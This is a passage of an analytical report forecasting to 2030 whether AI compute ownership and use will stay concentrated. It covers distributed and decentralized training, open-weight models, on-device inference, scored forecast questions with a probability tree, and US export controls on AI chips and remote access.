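The 2023 experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Developers can save more by sending each number in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and holding back the rest for a later round. Applying these savings one after another to Epoch AI's example gives the following times:

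| Method | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits per number | About 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 10.7 years |
| The same, with 4 bits per number | 1.3 years |
| The same, sending only the largest quarter of the changes | 4 months |

The last figure excludes the time needed to send labels identifying the changed parameters, about three months. Sites can compute while they communicate, so not all of this time is lost. But by the end of 2025, developers had not tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination, and each one reduces quality somewhat. Using eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the training compute. If that loss kept compounding at the same rate, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one.

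### One company joining its own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect their own data centers from communities that train models over the internet. The companies are much further ahead. Google trained Gemini across several sites, according to *Multicluster training*, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

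A company with its own fiber can train across many sites without exchanging gradients less often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites could exchange full gradients in under a quarter of a second if each link carried 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The 4,800-kilometer network connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

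Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses, which are simpler to operate, until they cannot get enough power in one place. Spreading a training run over 23 sites that one company owns would not make ownership less centralized.

Google's latest version of the method, Decoupled DiLoCo, is mainly a way to cope with broken hardware. Each group of chips trains continuously, while a separate program on ordinary CPUs merges the updates that have arrived and waits only briefly for late ones. A failure therefore stops one group instead of the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which means one failure every 26 seconds. Standard training did useful work 27% of the time, or 58% when it could continue on the remaining healthy chips, while training with eight decoupled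 groups reached 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well on text and image tests as one trained by the standard method.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) puts the bandwidth needed to connect eight data centers for training at 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. That model is far smaller than frontier models, and the paper's million-chip results come from simulated failures in runs on roughly a thousand real chips.

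The decoupled groups can also use different chips. In a test with two kinds of TPU, the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further random delays. Making all the groups wait for the slowest left 16% of the capacity idle, while the decoupled version kept all the chips busy and produced a model of the same quality. A company with several generations of in-house chips could therefore keep the old ones in use for longer, which makes it easier to recover the cost of custom designs and benefits the largest owners most.

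Smaller owners could also pool their data centers. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, consider distributed training as a way around Europe's small, fragmented chip stock and its lack of sites with enough power. But they say Europe lags mainly because of a shortage of capital, which distributed training does not fix.

### Many owners pooling their machines

As of March 2026, the largest training run by independent owners had produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that anyone with suitable hardware could join. A validator program tested whether participants' updates reduced the model's errors on sample data, and a blockchain system rewarded useful work. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and each round combined updates from an average of 17.

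Participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. For each block of 4,096 parameters, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each change's value and 12 for its position. A block therefore needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

A home connection probably could not match the reported speed of these exchanges. Lidin and colleagues report pauses of about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes even after 146-fold compression. Downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes and leave the chips idle about a third of the time, compared with the reported 5%. The numbers fit much better if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

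Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which would cost $240,000 to $320,000 at the prices Epoch AI reports, so participants were not ordinary households. Open participation spread control of the training run from one company to a few dozen well-equipped companies or individuals.

The model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in its own data centers on nearly twice as much data. It did slightly better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). *ImportAI 449* calls the new model standard for 2023 or 2024 and says it might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

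Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 operations. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate, a thousand times as many. The compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the compute used in frontier runs about fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

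Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks can collect that much compute this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's idle machines. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a frontier-scale AI site. But Bitcoin reached that size by attracting industrial miners, and an AI network that paid participants well enough to grow that large might end up equally concentrated.

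Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across many machines. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely have to wait for each other. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. However, the company trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

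The companies that can afford frontier training have little reason to train over the internet, because their own data centers are more efficient. Distributed training by many owners is therefore likely to produce models that are useful but well behind the frontier.

### Falling compute per capability

Developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of capability because they find better training methods and data. Newer chips also deliver more computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

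The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of such gains. The access effect lets more developers afford to train a model of a given quality, and the performance effect lets every developer train a better model on its existing budget. Large developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually reach new capabilities first.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, and chips improve by 44% a year per dollar, as Nvidia's did between the H100 and Blackwell. Each dollar then buys g = 3 × 1.44 = 4.3 times as much effective training compute every year. A developer with 1/k of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after ln k / ln g years:

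| Budget compared with the leader's | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1.6 years |
| One-hundredth | 3.1 years |
| One-thousandth | 4.7 years |

The calculation assumes that the compute needed falls to a third each year and that everyone learns of better methods immediately. The lags would be longer if the leaders kept their best methods secret. If the compute needed only halved each year, the developer with one-hundredth of the budget would need 4.4 years.

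The leader also improves over those years. Even if it never raised its budget, it would still have a hundred times the small developer's effective compute when the small developer reached the old frontier. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag but leave that ratio unchanged. Efficiency gains therefore spread any fixed capability widely, while those who spend most stay at the frontier. Their lead matters little for tasks that a cheap model already does well enough, but a company searching for new drugs or software flaws may always want the best model available.

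People who only want to run a model face a much shorter lag. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best model that could run on a single high-end gaming GPU matched the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. The GPU's owner didn't have to train that model, because a developer with a large cluster had trained and published it. The lag is probably longer in real work than on benchmarks, since developers can tune small models to do well on well-known tests. Short test questions are also a poor measure of how a model copes with a task that takes many hours.

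### Open-weight models

Open-weight models spread capability faster than falling training costs do, because a developer pays to train a model once and each further user pays only for the hardware to run it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by some months. In May 2026 Epoch AI said that DeepSeek's models were not far behind in quality and that demand for open-weight models might be surging.

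Cloud companies are among the main adopters of open-weight models, because they can host them without the developer's permission. Startups that make new inference chips, such as Etched and Taalas, also rely on these models, because they could not run a closed model without its developer's cooperation. Open weights therefore help these startups find customers. They also weaken the advantage of owning in-house chips, since many providers can offer the same model on different hardware and compete on price.

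Someone still has to pay for the training. Marin, an unusually open project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs, is training a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model's mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters, here 23 billion, for each token. By the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B but only about 1/200 as many as Grok 4. Even this run relied on compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori.

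The supply of near-frontier open-weight models therefore depends on a few organizations with large clusters, most of them companies, and each can keep its next model closed. People could go on using models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

The size of the models also limits who can run them privately. At one byte per parameter, Marin's model takes up 535 gigabytes. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would nearly fill three, and a practical server would need at least four, which would cost $120,000 to $160,000 in total. Many companies, universities and hospitals could afford that, but few households could. For most people, an open-weight model of this size widens the choice of providers but still runs in a data center.

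### Chips in phones, PCs and small servers

A device that people already own can run a model if the model fits in its memory and the chip can read it fast enough. As in a data center, the chip reads every active parameter for each token it writes, so the highest possible speed for one user is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active parameters

A recent high-end phone can spare roughly 4 gigabytes of memory for a model, read 60 gigabytes per second and perform 40 trillion operations per second. At 4 bits per parameter, it can hold a model with 8 billion parameters. It must read the whole model to generate each token, which limits it to 15 tokens per second, somewhat faster than most people read. Each token also takes about 16 billion operations, which the phone's AI circuits could do 2,500 times a second. Memory speed is therefore the bottleneck by a factor of more than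 150, and a phone chip with twice as many arithmetic units would not generate text any faster.

Arithmetic speed matters more when the phone reads a prompt. This phone would need at least four seconds to read a 10,000-token document, and probably several times that, because chips rarely reach their peak rates.

The same calculation for larger devices, again with round numbers, shows that a device can run short of either capacity or bandwidth:

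| Device | Memory for the model | Bandwidth | Largest model at 4 bits | Top speed with every parameter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4 GB | 60 GB/s | 8 billion parameters | 15 tokens/s |
| PC with a high-end gaming GPU | 24 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 48 billion | 75 tokens/s |
| Small desktop AI computer | 100 GB | 250 GB/s | 200 billion | 2.5 tokens/s |

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the memory bandwidth needed to generate each token, but not the memory capacity needed to hold the model. At 4 bits, Marin's model would read about 11.5 gigabytes per token, so a desktop computer with 250 gigabytes per second of bandwidth could generate about 22 tokens per second. But the full model takes up 268 gigabytes, more than twice what that computer can hold. Cheap, plentiful memory would therefore do more than faster processors to bring larger models to personal devices. Single-model chips like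 Taalas's avoid the bandwidth problem but cannot be updated.

Data centers are competing with device makers for memory, most of which comes from the same few companies. If phone and PC makers respond to higher prices by putting less of it in their devices, the models that run on those devices will grow more slowly, no matter how much the processors improve.

People buy their devices anyway, so running a model on a device's own chip costs them only the electricity. The same advantage helped smartphones spread custom processors.

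### Where the growth of inference leads

Running a model for many users at once costs less per token than running it for one person, because a data center chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for each of them, while a phone has to read the parameters for every token it produces. This favors Google's and Amazon's inference chips over chips in devices whenever computing cost decides where a model runs.

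For many everyday requests, such as drafting a message or translating a sign, privacy and offline use can matter more than the cost of computing. Higher cloud prices would make running AI on phones and PCs even more attractive. The price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Recent growth in demand has been mainly for work that suits data centers. Coding and other agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, drove much of the demand for frontier models in early 2026, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. In a projection it calls naive, Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. The two companies may not be able to keep growing at that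 rate, but the projection shows how quickly inference for a few successful models could concentrate the use of compute.

How dispersed inference looks will depend partly on whether one counts requests or tokens. Suppose a person asks a phone 50 questions a day and each answer takes 500 tokens, or 25,000 tokens a day. An agent that runs all day in a data center at 100 tokens per second generates 8.6 million, about as many as the phones of 350 such people. Phones and PCs could therefore answer most of the questions people ask while data centers generate most tokens and do nearly all the computing.

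## Building the forecast

The claim that AI compute will "stay centralized" can't be scored, because "centralized" has several meanings and no threshold. This forecast therefore uses five narrower questions that can be scored by the end of 2030, mostly with data Epoch AI already publishes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who holds AI chips, its *AI Chip Sales* tracks new chips by designer and quarter, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers use.

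| Question | Measure | Data | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Share of all AI compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the latest published quarter | Epoch AI's owner data | 71% (end of 2025) |
| Are new chips in-house? | Share of the last four quarters' new capacity that stays with the company that commissioned the chip | Epoch AI's sales data, less reported outside sales | About 28% |
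| Does one owner supply the largest training run? | Whether one company's chips did at least 90% of the work in the largest run with a public estimate | Developers' disclosures and Epoch AI's estimates | Probably yes, for xAI's Grok 4 |
| How far behind is consumer hardware? | Months between the best model overall and an equally good one that fits on one high-end gaming GPU | A repeat of Epoch AI's August 2025 comparison | 6–12 months |
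| Who uses the chips? | Share of running compute used by the five leading developers at the end of 2029 | Epoch AI's user data | 38% (end of 2025) |

The 28% is a rough estimate. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes 80–85% of this revenue to computing hardware rather than networking, and puts the price of the latest Blackwell GPU at $38,000 to $49,000. Nvidia therefore sold about 2 million GPUs, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in roughly the same period, which is 28% of the two combined. Including Amazon's Trainium would raise this share, while including AMD and Huawei, or excluding TPUs that Google sells to others, would lower it.

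The scoring rules need to set the date to be scored and the installation delay in advance. Epoch AI published its end-of-2025 estimates for developers in September 2026, so the end of 2029 is probably the latest date it will cover by December 2030. The 38% assumes a one-quarter installation delay, and assuming two quarters would give 51%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. That hardly matters while the stock is tripling every year, but it would matter more if growth slowed and owners began switching off chips from 2023 and 2024.

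### Extrapolating the cycle

Extended past 2027, Makimoto's curve points to a decade of customization. Makimoto gives no market shares, so the curve indicates only the direction of change. The in-house share of new capacity should be higher in 2030 than in 2027, and custom chips should grow faster than GPUs over those years.

JPMorgan forecasts that custom chips will make up 41% of AI accelerators shipped in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 55% in 2028, according to 李 (2026), in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*. Nearly all of this rise would come too early to fit Makimoto's cycle, during its standardizing decade, and the share would barely grow in the first full year of the customizing decade. A defender of the cycle could move the turning point back to about 2023, but the forecast would then no longer rest on the ten-year calendar.

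The curve also doesn't show who will use the chips, since computing reached new users in decades of both standardized and customized chips. It has been right at most twice, so it justifies raising the probability of an in-house majority by perhaps five percentage points.

### Extrapolating shares

A more direct method is to extend the growth of the leading developers. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third a year:

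share after t years = starting share × (4/3)^t

From 20%, the share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Starting share | Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 84% |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 63% |
| 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 43% |
| 20% | 2.5× | 2× | 61% |

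Epoch AI put the two labs at 15–20% at the end of 2025, so the 15% row starts from an equally defensible value.

The illustration also has the two labs taking about 95% of all new capacity in the fifth year, while the combined compute available to Google, Meta, other developers and cloud customers grows by only 28%. This is unlikely because Google and Meta earn their money from advertising systems that run on these chips, and they would not easily let the labs take so much of the new supply.

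Money is another obstacle. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. It finds that this spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the labs can no longer grow by taking a larger share, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double each year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030.

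Analysts expect much less. JPMorgan projects cloud companies' capital spending at $953 billion in 2026, $1.41 trillion in 2027 and $1.54 trillion in 2028, so growth would fall from 48% to 9%. Memory prices make the outlook tighter still. TrendForce expects capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% to 68%. If both estimates are right, spending on everything else will fall by about 9% in 2027. DIGITIMES also cites high interest rates, new tariffs and a power shortage that has left many North American data centers unfinished.

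Spending limits would slow the labs' growth but wouldn't necessarily stop their share from rising, because it rises whenever they grow faster than others. In the last row of the table, everyone grows much more slowly and the labs' share still reaches 61%.

To go from 38% to 50% of running compute in the four years to the end of 2029, the five leading developers together need to grow their compute only about 7% a year faster than the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of all chips sold rose by about two-thirds in 2025 alone.

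### Reasoning from cost

The cost of custom chips depends on conditions that could change before 2030, and each change would affect a different part of the forecast.

In the base case of the buy-or-build formula, a custom chip becomes uneconomical once the merchant price falls by 43%, to $20,000. For a chip with 0.92 of a GPU's speed, like the TPU, the price would have to fall to about $13,000. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak rate on transformers and GPUs 70–80%. With those rates factored in, Nvidia would have to cut its price by nearly 70% to make a TPU-like chip uneconomical.

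A price cut that large looks unlikely. Even if lower prices explained the whole drop in gross margin that Nvidia forecasts for next quarter, the cut would be only about 12%. That would raise the base-case break-even volume from 56,000 to about 76,000 chips, which would not be a problem for Google or Amazon. Nvidia would have a stronger reason to cut prices if demand weakened, because its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Cheaper GPUs would help smaller developers most, so a price war would lower the in-house share and might also spread use across more developers.

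If a new kind of model ran badly on existing custom chips, the chips' relative speed would fall. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the base-case break-even volume to 250,000 chips. Owners of custom chips would go back to GPUs, but the same developers would probably still be the ones who could afford to train the new models.

If design costs drop, more companies would design chips, but the in-house share of capacity would change little because the companies that buy most of the chips already have designs.

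All three changes have a larger effect on which chips companies use than on which companies use them.

### What published forecasts say, and how they have done

Analysts disagree about when custom chips will overtake GPUs and, in part, about how to measure it. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected custom chips to outsell GPUs in 2026. Three months later, TrendForce (2026) forecast that GPU systems would make up 69.7% of AI servers shipped in 2026 and custom systems 27.8%. The first forecast counts chips and the second counts servers, but the first now looks too early even for chips. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* puts the crossover in 2028, when it expects custom chip shipments to pass 15 million. DIGITIMES expects about 15 million in 2027.

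GPUs stay ahead for longer in revenue forecasts. A December 2025 DIGITIMES report, described in AAP's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030*, projects that packaging revenue from GPUs will still be more than 40% higher than from custom chips in 2030. TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators*, from early 2025, projects that GPUs will account for $342 billion of a $457 billion market in 2030, or 75%.

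| Forecast | What it counts | Custom chips overtake GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2025 | Chips | 2026 |
| JPMorgan, September 2026 (via 李) | Chips | 2027 |
| DIGITIMES, October 2026 | High-end chips | 2027 |
| Counterpoint Research, undated | Chips | 2028 |
| DIGITIMES, December 2025 (via AAP) | Packaging revenue | Not by 2030 |
| TechInsights, early 2025 | Chip revenue | Not by 2030 |

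Forecasts of market size have quickly become outdated. In January 2026, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) raised the firm's 2030 forecast from $457 billion to more than $800 billion. By October 2026, Nvidia's data center sales alone, including networking, were running at $430 billion a year.

Even if most of the chips shipped were custom, they would probably still provide less than half of computing capacity. If the average GPU does twice as many operations as the average custom chip, custom chips would make up about 42% of new capacity, based on DIGITIMES's shipment figures for 2027. The in-house share would be smaller, because some of those chips are TPUs that Google sells.

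The most detailed forecast of who will use the compute is the one behind AI 2027, from April 2025. It has the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Enough time has passed to check some of it:

| AI 2027's projection | What happened |
|---|---|
| World stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
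| Leading lab using 9% of the stock around the end of 2025 | OpenAI, at about 9% of chips sold |
| xAI adding 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025 | xAI owned 0.55 million in total |
| China's four largest cloud companies holding 8–9% | All Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips |
| $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 | An annual rate approaching $1 trillion |
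| Leading lab's revenue at an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026 | Anthropic reportedly near $45 billion by May |

AI 2027's forecast of the total compute stock was close partly because two errors offset each other. It assumed 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's later figures imply about 6.7 million, and it then assumed slower growth than occurred. Its weakest projections are for individual companies, such as xAI.

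AI 2027 projects that at the end of 2027, OpenAI will use 20% of the world's compute, Google's frontier work 16%, xAI 12% and Meta's frontier work 6%. Together they would use more than half even without Anthropic, two years before the date in the scoring question. It projects little change in ownership, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon at 18% each and Meta at 9%. This matches the evidence so far that use is concentrating much faster than ownership. However, the projections for use depend on Google and Meta raising the share of their compute used for frontier work from about 30% in 2024 to 90% and 80%, which would leave little for their advertising systems or Google's cloud customers.

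### A small probability tree

The forecast combines two yes-or-no questions: whether in-house chips supply more than half of new capacity, and whether the five leading developers use more than half of running compute. TPUs that Google sells outright count as merchant chips rather than in-house ones. The three inputs are judgments, and none comes from a published source.

- **In-house chips supply most new capacity: 30%.** They are at about 28% now, and 2027 shipments suggest at most about 42%. JPMorgan expects the custom share to level off after that, and Nvidia holds most of the packaging capacity. On the other side, Broadcom's agreement to supply Google with TPUs runs to 2031 and its value rises every year.
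- **Use is concentrated, if in-house chips dominate: 80%.** The largest in-house programs belong to Google, which has its own frontier lab, and Amazon, which supplies Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **Use is concentrated, if merchant chips dominate: 70%.** The five developers need only a small growth advantage, and they also buy or rent most of their compute as Nvidia GPUs. Smaller buyers are growing quickly too, though. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises rose 195% in a year, while its sales to hyperscale customers rose about 71%.

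Multiplying along the branches gives four outcomes:

| | Five developers use more than half | They use half or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house chips dominate | 24% | 6% | 30% |
| Merchant chips dominate | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Total | 73% | 27% | 100% |

The most likely outcome is concentrated use on merchant chips. Moving each input up and down by 15 points, with the others held fixed, shows how much the 73% depends on each:

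| Input | Range | Chance that use is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| In-house chips dominate | 15–45% | 71.5–74.5% |
| Concentrated use, given in-house chips | 65–95% | 68.5–77.5% |
| Concentrated use, given merchant chips | 55–85% | 62.5–83.5% |

The customization cycle affects only the odds of in-house dominance, the input that matters least. Changing those odds moves the result by the size of the change times the gap between the two conditional probabilities. That gap is 10 points here, so a 30-point swing in the odds moves the result by 3 points. Someone who believes that custom chips strongly concentrate use might set the conditional probabilities at 90% and 50%, and the same swing would then move the result by 12 points. The cycle is therefore worth predicting only if the gap is large.

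Dispersed use in this tree still means large data centers, because most of the remaining compute belongs to cloud companies, advertisers' platforms and other developers. Dispersal to thousands of independent owners is far less likely, and the other questions bear on it more directly:

| By the end of 2030 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The five hyperscalers own at least 60% of AI compute | 70% | Smaller clouds and outside investors are buying faster |
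| One owner's chips do at least 90% of the largest training run | 65% | A lab may combine chips rented from several clouds |
| A gaming GPU runs a model no more than 12 months behind the frontier | 45% | Expensive memory, and tasks that need larger models |

If the training-run question resolves "no", it will probably be because one developer rented compute from several owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates to a leading system in 2030 with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, nearly nine times the power of the largest site in November 2026. An open network is very unlikely to assemble anything comparable.

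### Signs that should change the odds

The most useful signs for updating the forecast appear on a known schedule and are much more likely under one outcome than the other. For example, a sign that is twice as likely when use is concentrating as when it is not would raise the 73% probability to about 84%.

- **The five developers' share at the end of 2026.** Epoch AI could publish this in the second half of 2027. A share above 45%, on the one-quarter installation delay, would put them well ahead of the pace they need. A share below 38% would be the strongest single piece of evidence for dispersal.
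- **Capital spending in 2027.** If cloud companies fall well short of JPMorgan's $1.41 trillion, the question is who cuts first. Canceled leases at OpenAI or Anthropic would lower the odds of concentrated use, while cuts by small cloud companies would raise them.
- **GPU prices.** A drop of more than a third in the price of current Nvidia chips would bring many custom designs close to the point where they save nothing, and should roughly halve the 30%.
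- **TPU sales to small buyers.** Large sales to smaller cloud companies or universities would turn the TPU into a merchant chip in practice and lower the 30%.
- **A new model design that runs poorly on TPUs and Trainium.** The clearest evidence would be a leading lab moving its training back to GPUs.
- **Larger training runs by independent owners.** If these runs keep growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's 5 × 10^23 operations, one of about 10^25 should appear by spring 2027. A miss would push their projected catch-up date well past 2031.
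- **Closed weights.** If the Chinese labs that publish the best open-weight models stopped doing so, the lag on consumer hardware would lengthen within months, whatever happened to chips.

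## Where safety rules could take hold under each outcome

The outcomes in the forecast differ in how many control points they leave. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through compute more easily than through data, algorithms or trained models, because compute has four useful properties. Only some of these depend on concentration:

| Property | Why it helps | Does it depend on concentration? |
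|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of power | Yes, of sites |
| Excludable | A seller or owner can keep people away from a physical chip | Not in principle, but a few sellers are easier to supervise than many |
| Quantifiable | Officials can measure and compare amounts of compute | No |
| Made by few firms | Rules for a handful of companies cover nearly every advanced chip | Yes, of manufacturing |

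The forecast's probability tree covers how concentrated the use of compute is among developers, which is separate from how concentrated compute is in large sites and how concentrated chip production is. If the five leading developers lost half their share to fifty other companies with large data centers, satellites could still detect the sites and TSMC would still make the chips. Sites would be harder to detect if compute moved to many small ones, and chip supply would be harder to regulate if production moved to factories that the same rules cannot reach.

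Sastry and colleagues expect these properties to help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules. The paper's 19 authors recommend no particular policy and disagree about which policies would be desirable.

### Export licenses set by chip performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a license mainly by their speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

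TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By industry convention, each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The strictest export-control category starts at a TPP of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their silicon area.

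The definition covers GPUs, TPUs, field-programmable chips and ASICs, so AI hardware would stay under the rules if the industry shifted toward custom chips. It leaves out phones. A phone that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a total processing performance (TPP) of only 320. BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory separately, which affects Chinese companies that design their own processors but need foreign memory.

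The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened them for Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, and for similar or weaker chips. BIS now reviews license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The Federal Register (2026) lists the conditions, including that a company can ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers.

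In May, BIS confirmed that the license requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Legitimate data center operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Since November 19, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

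An export license controls who gets a chip but not what the recipient trains on it. It also has no effect on an American developer that trains its models in the United States, where the largest known AI sites are.

### Duties on foundries

A foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses for a chip, but it can't easily judge the chip's performance from the customer's design files. Since January 2025, the US has therefore required foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways:

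- A designer that BIS has approved or authorized states that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

The transistor limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory, at 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has 80 billion transistors.

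BIS chose to collect information through foundries because so few of them can make these chips. These foundries can report on a much larger number of designers and packaging companies, which keeps compliance costs down.

Foundries file quarterly reports only about "authorized" designers, which meet BIS's criteria but are not yet on its approved list. The original list named 33 companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Foundries therefore don't have to report on the companies with the largest in-house chip programs. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but OpenAI's design partner Broadcom was, so whether foundries must report on Jalapeño depends on whether OpenAI or Broadcom counts as its designer.

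BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives companies until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, a company that has applied can count as authorized for only 180 days. The November rule also made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips.

### Cloud customers and the remote-access rule

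A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to bring controls on remote access to chips closer to the controls on shipping them.

The rule regulates the hardware rather than the cloud service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement can also apply if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

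"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size running at a little over 40% of its peak rate would take about a year to do 10^25 operations. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones that share work. The roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies reportedly rent abroad are more than 1,300 times the threshold. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, because they do not pose the same security threat.

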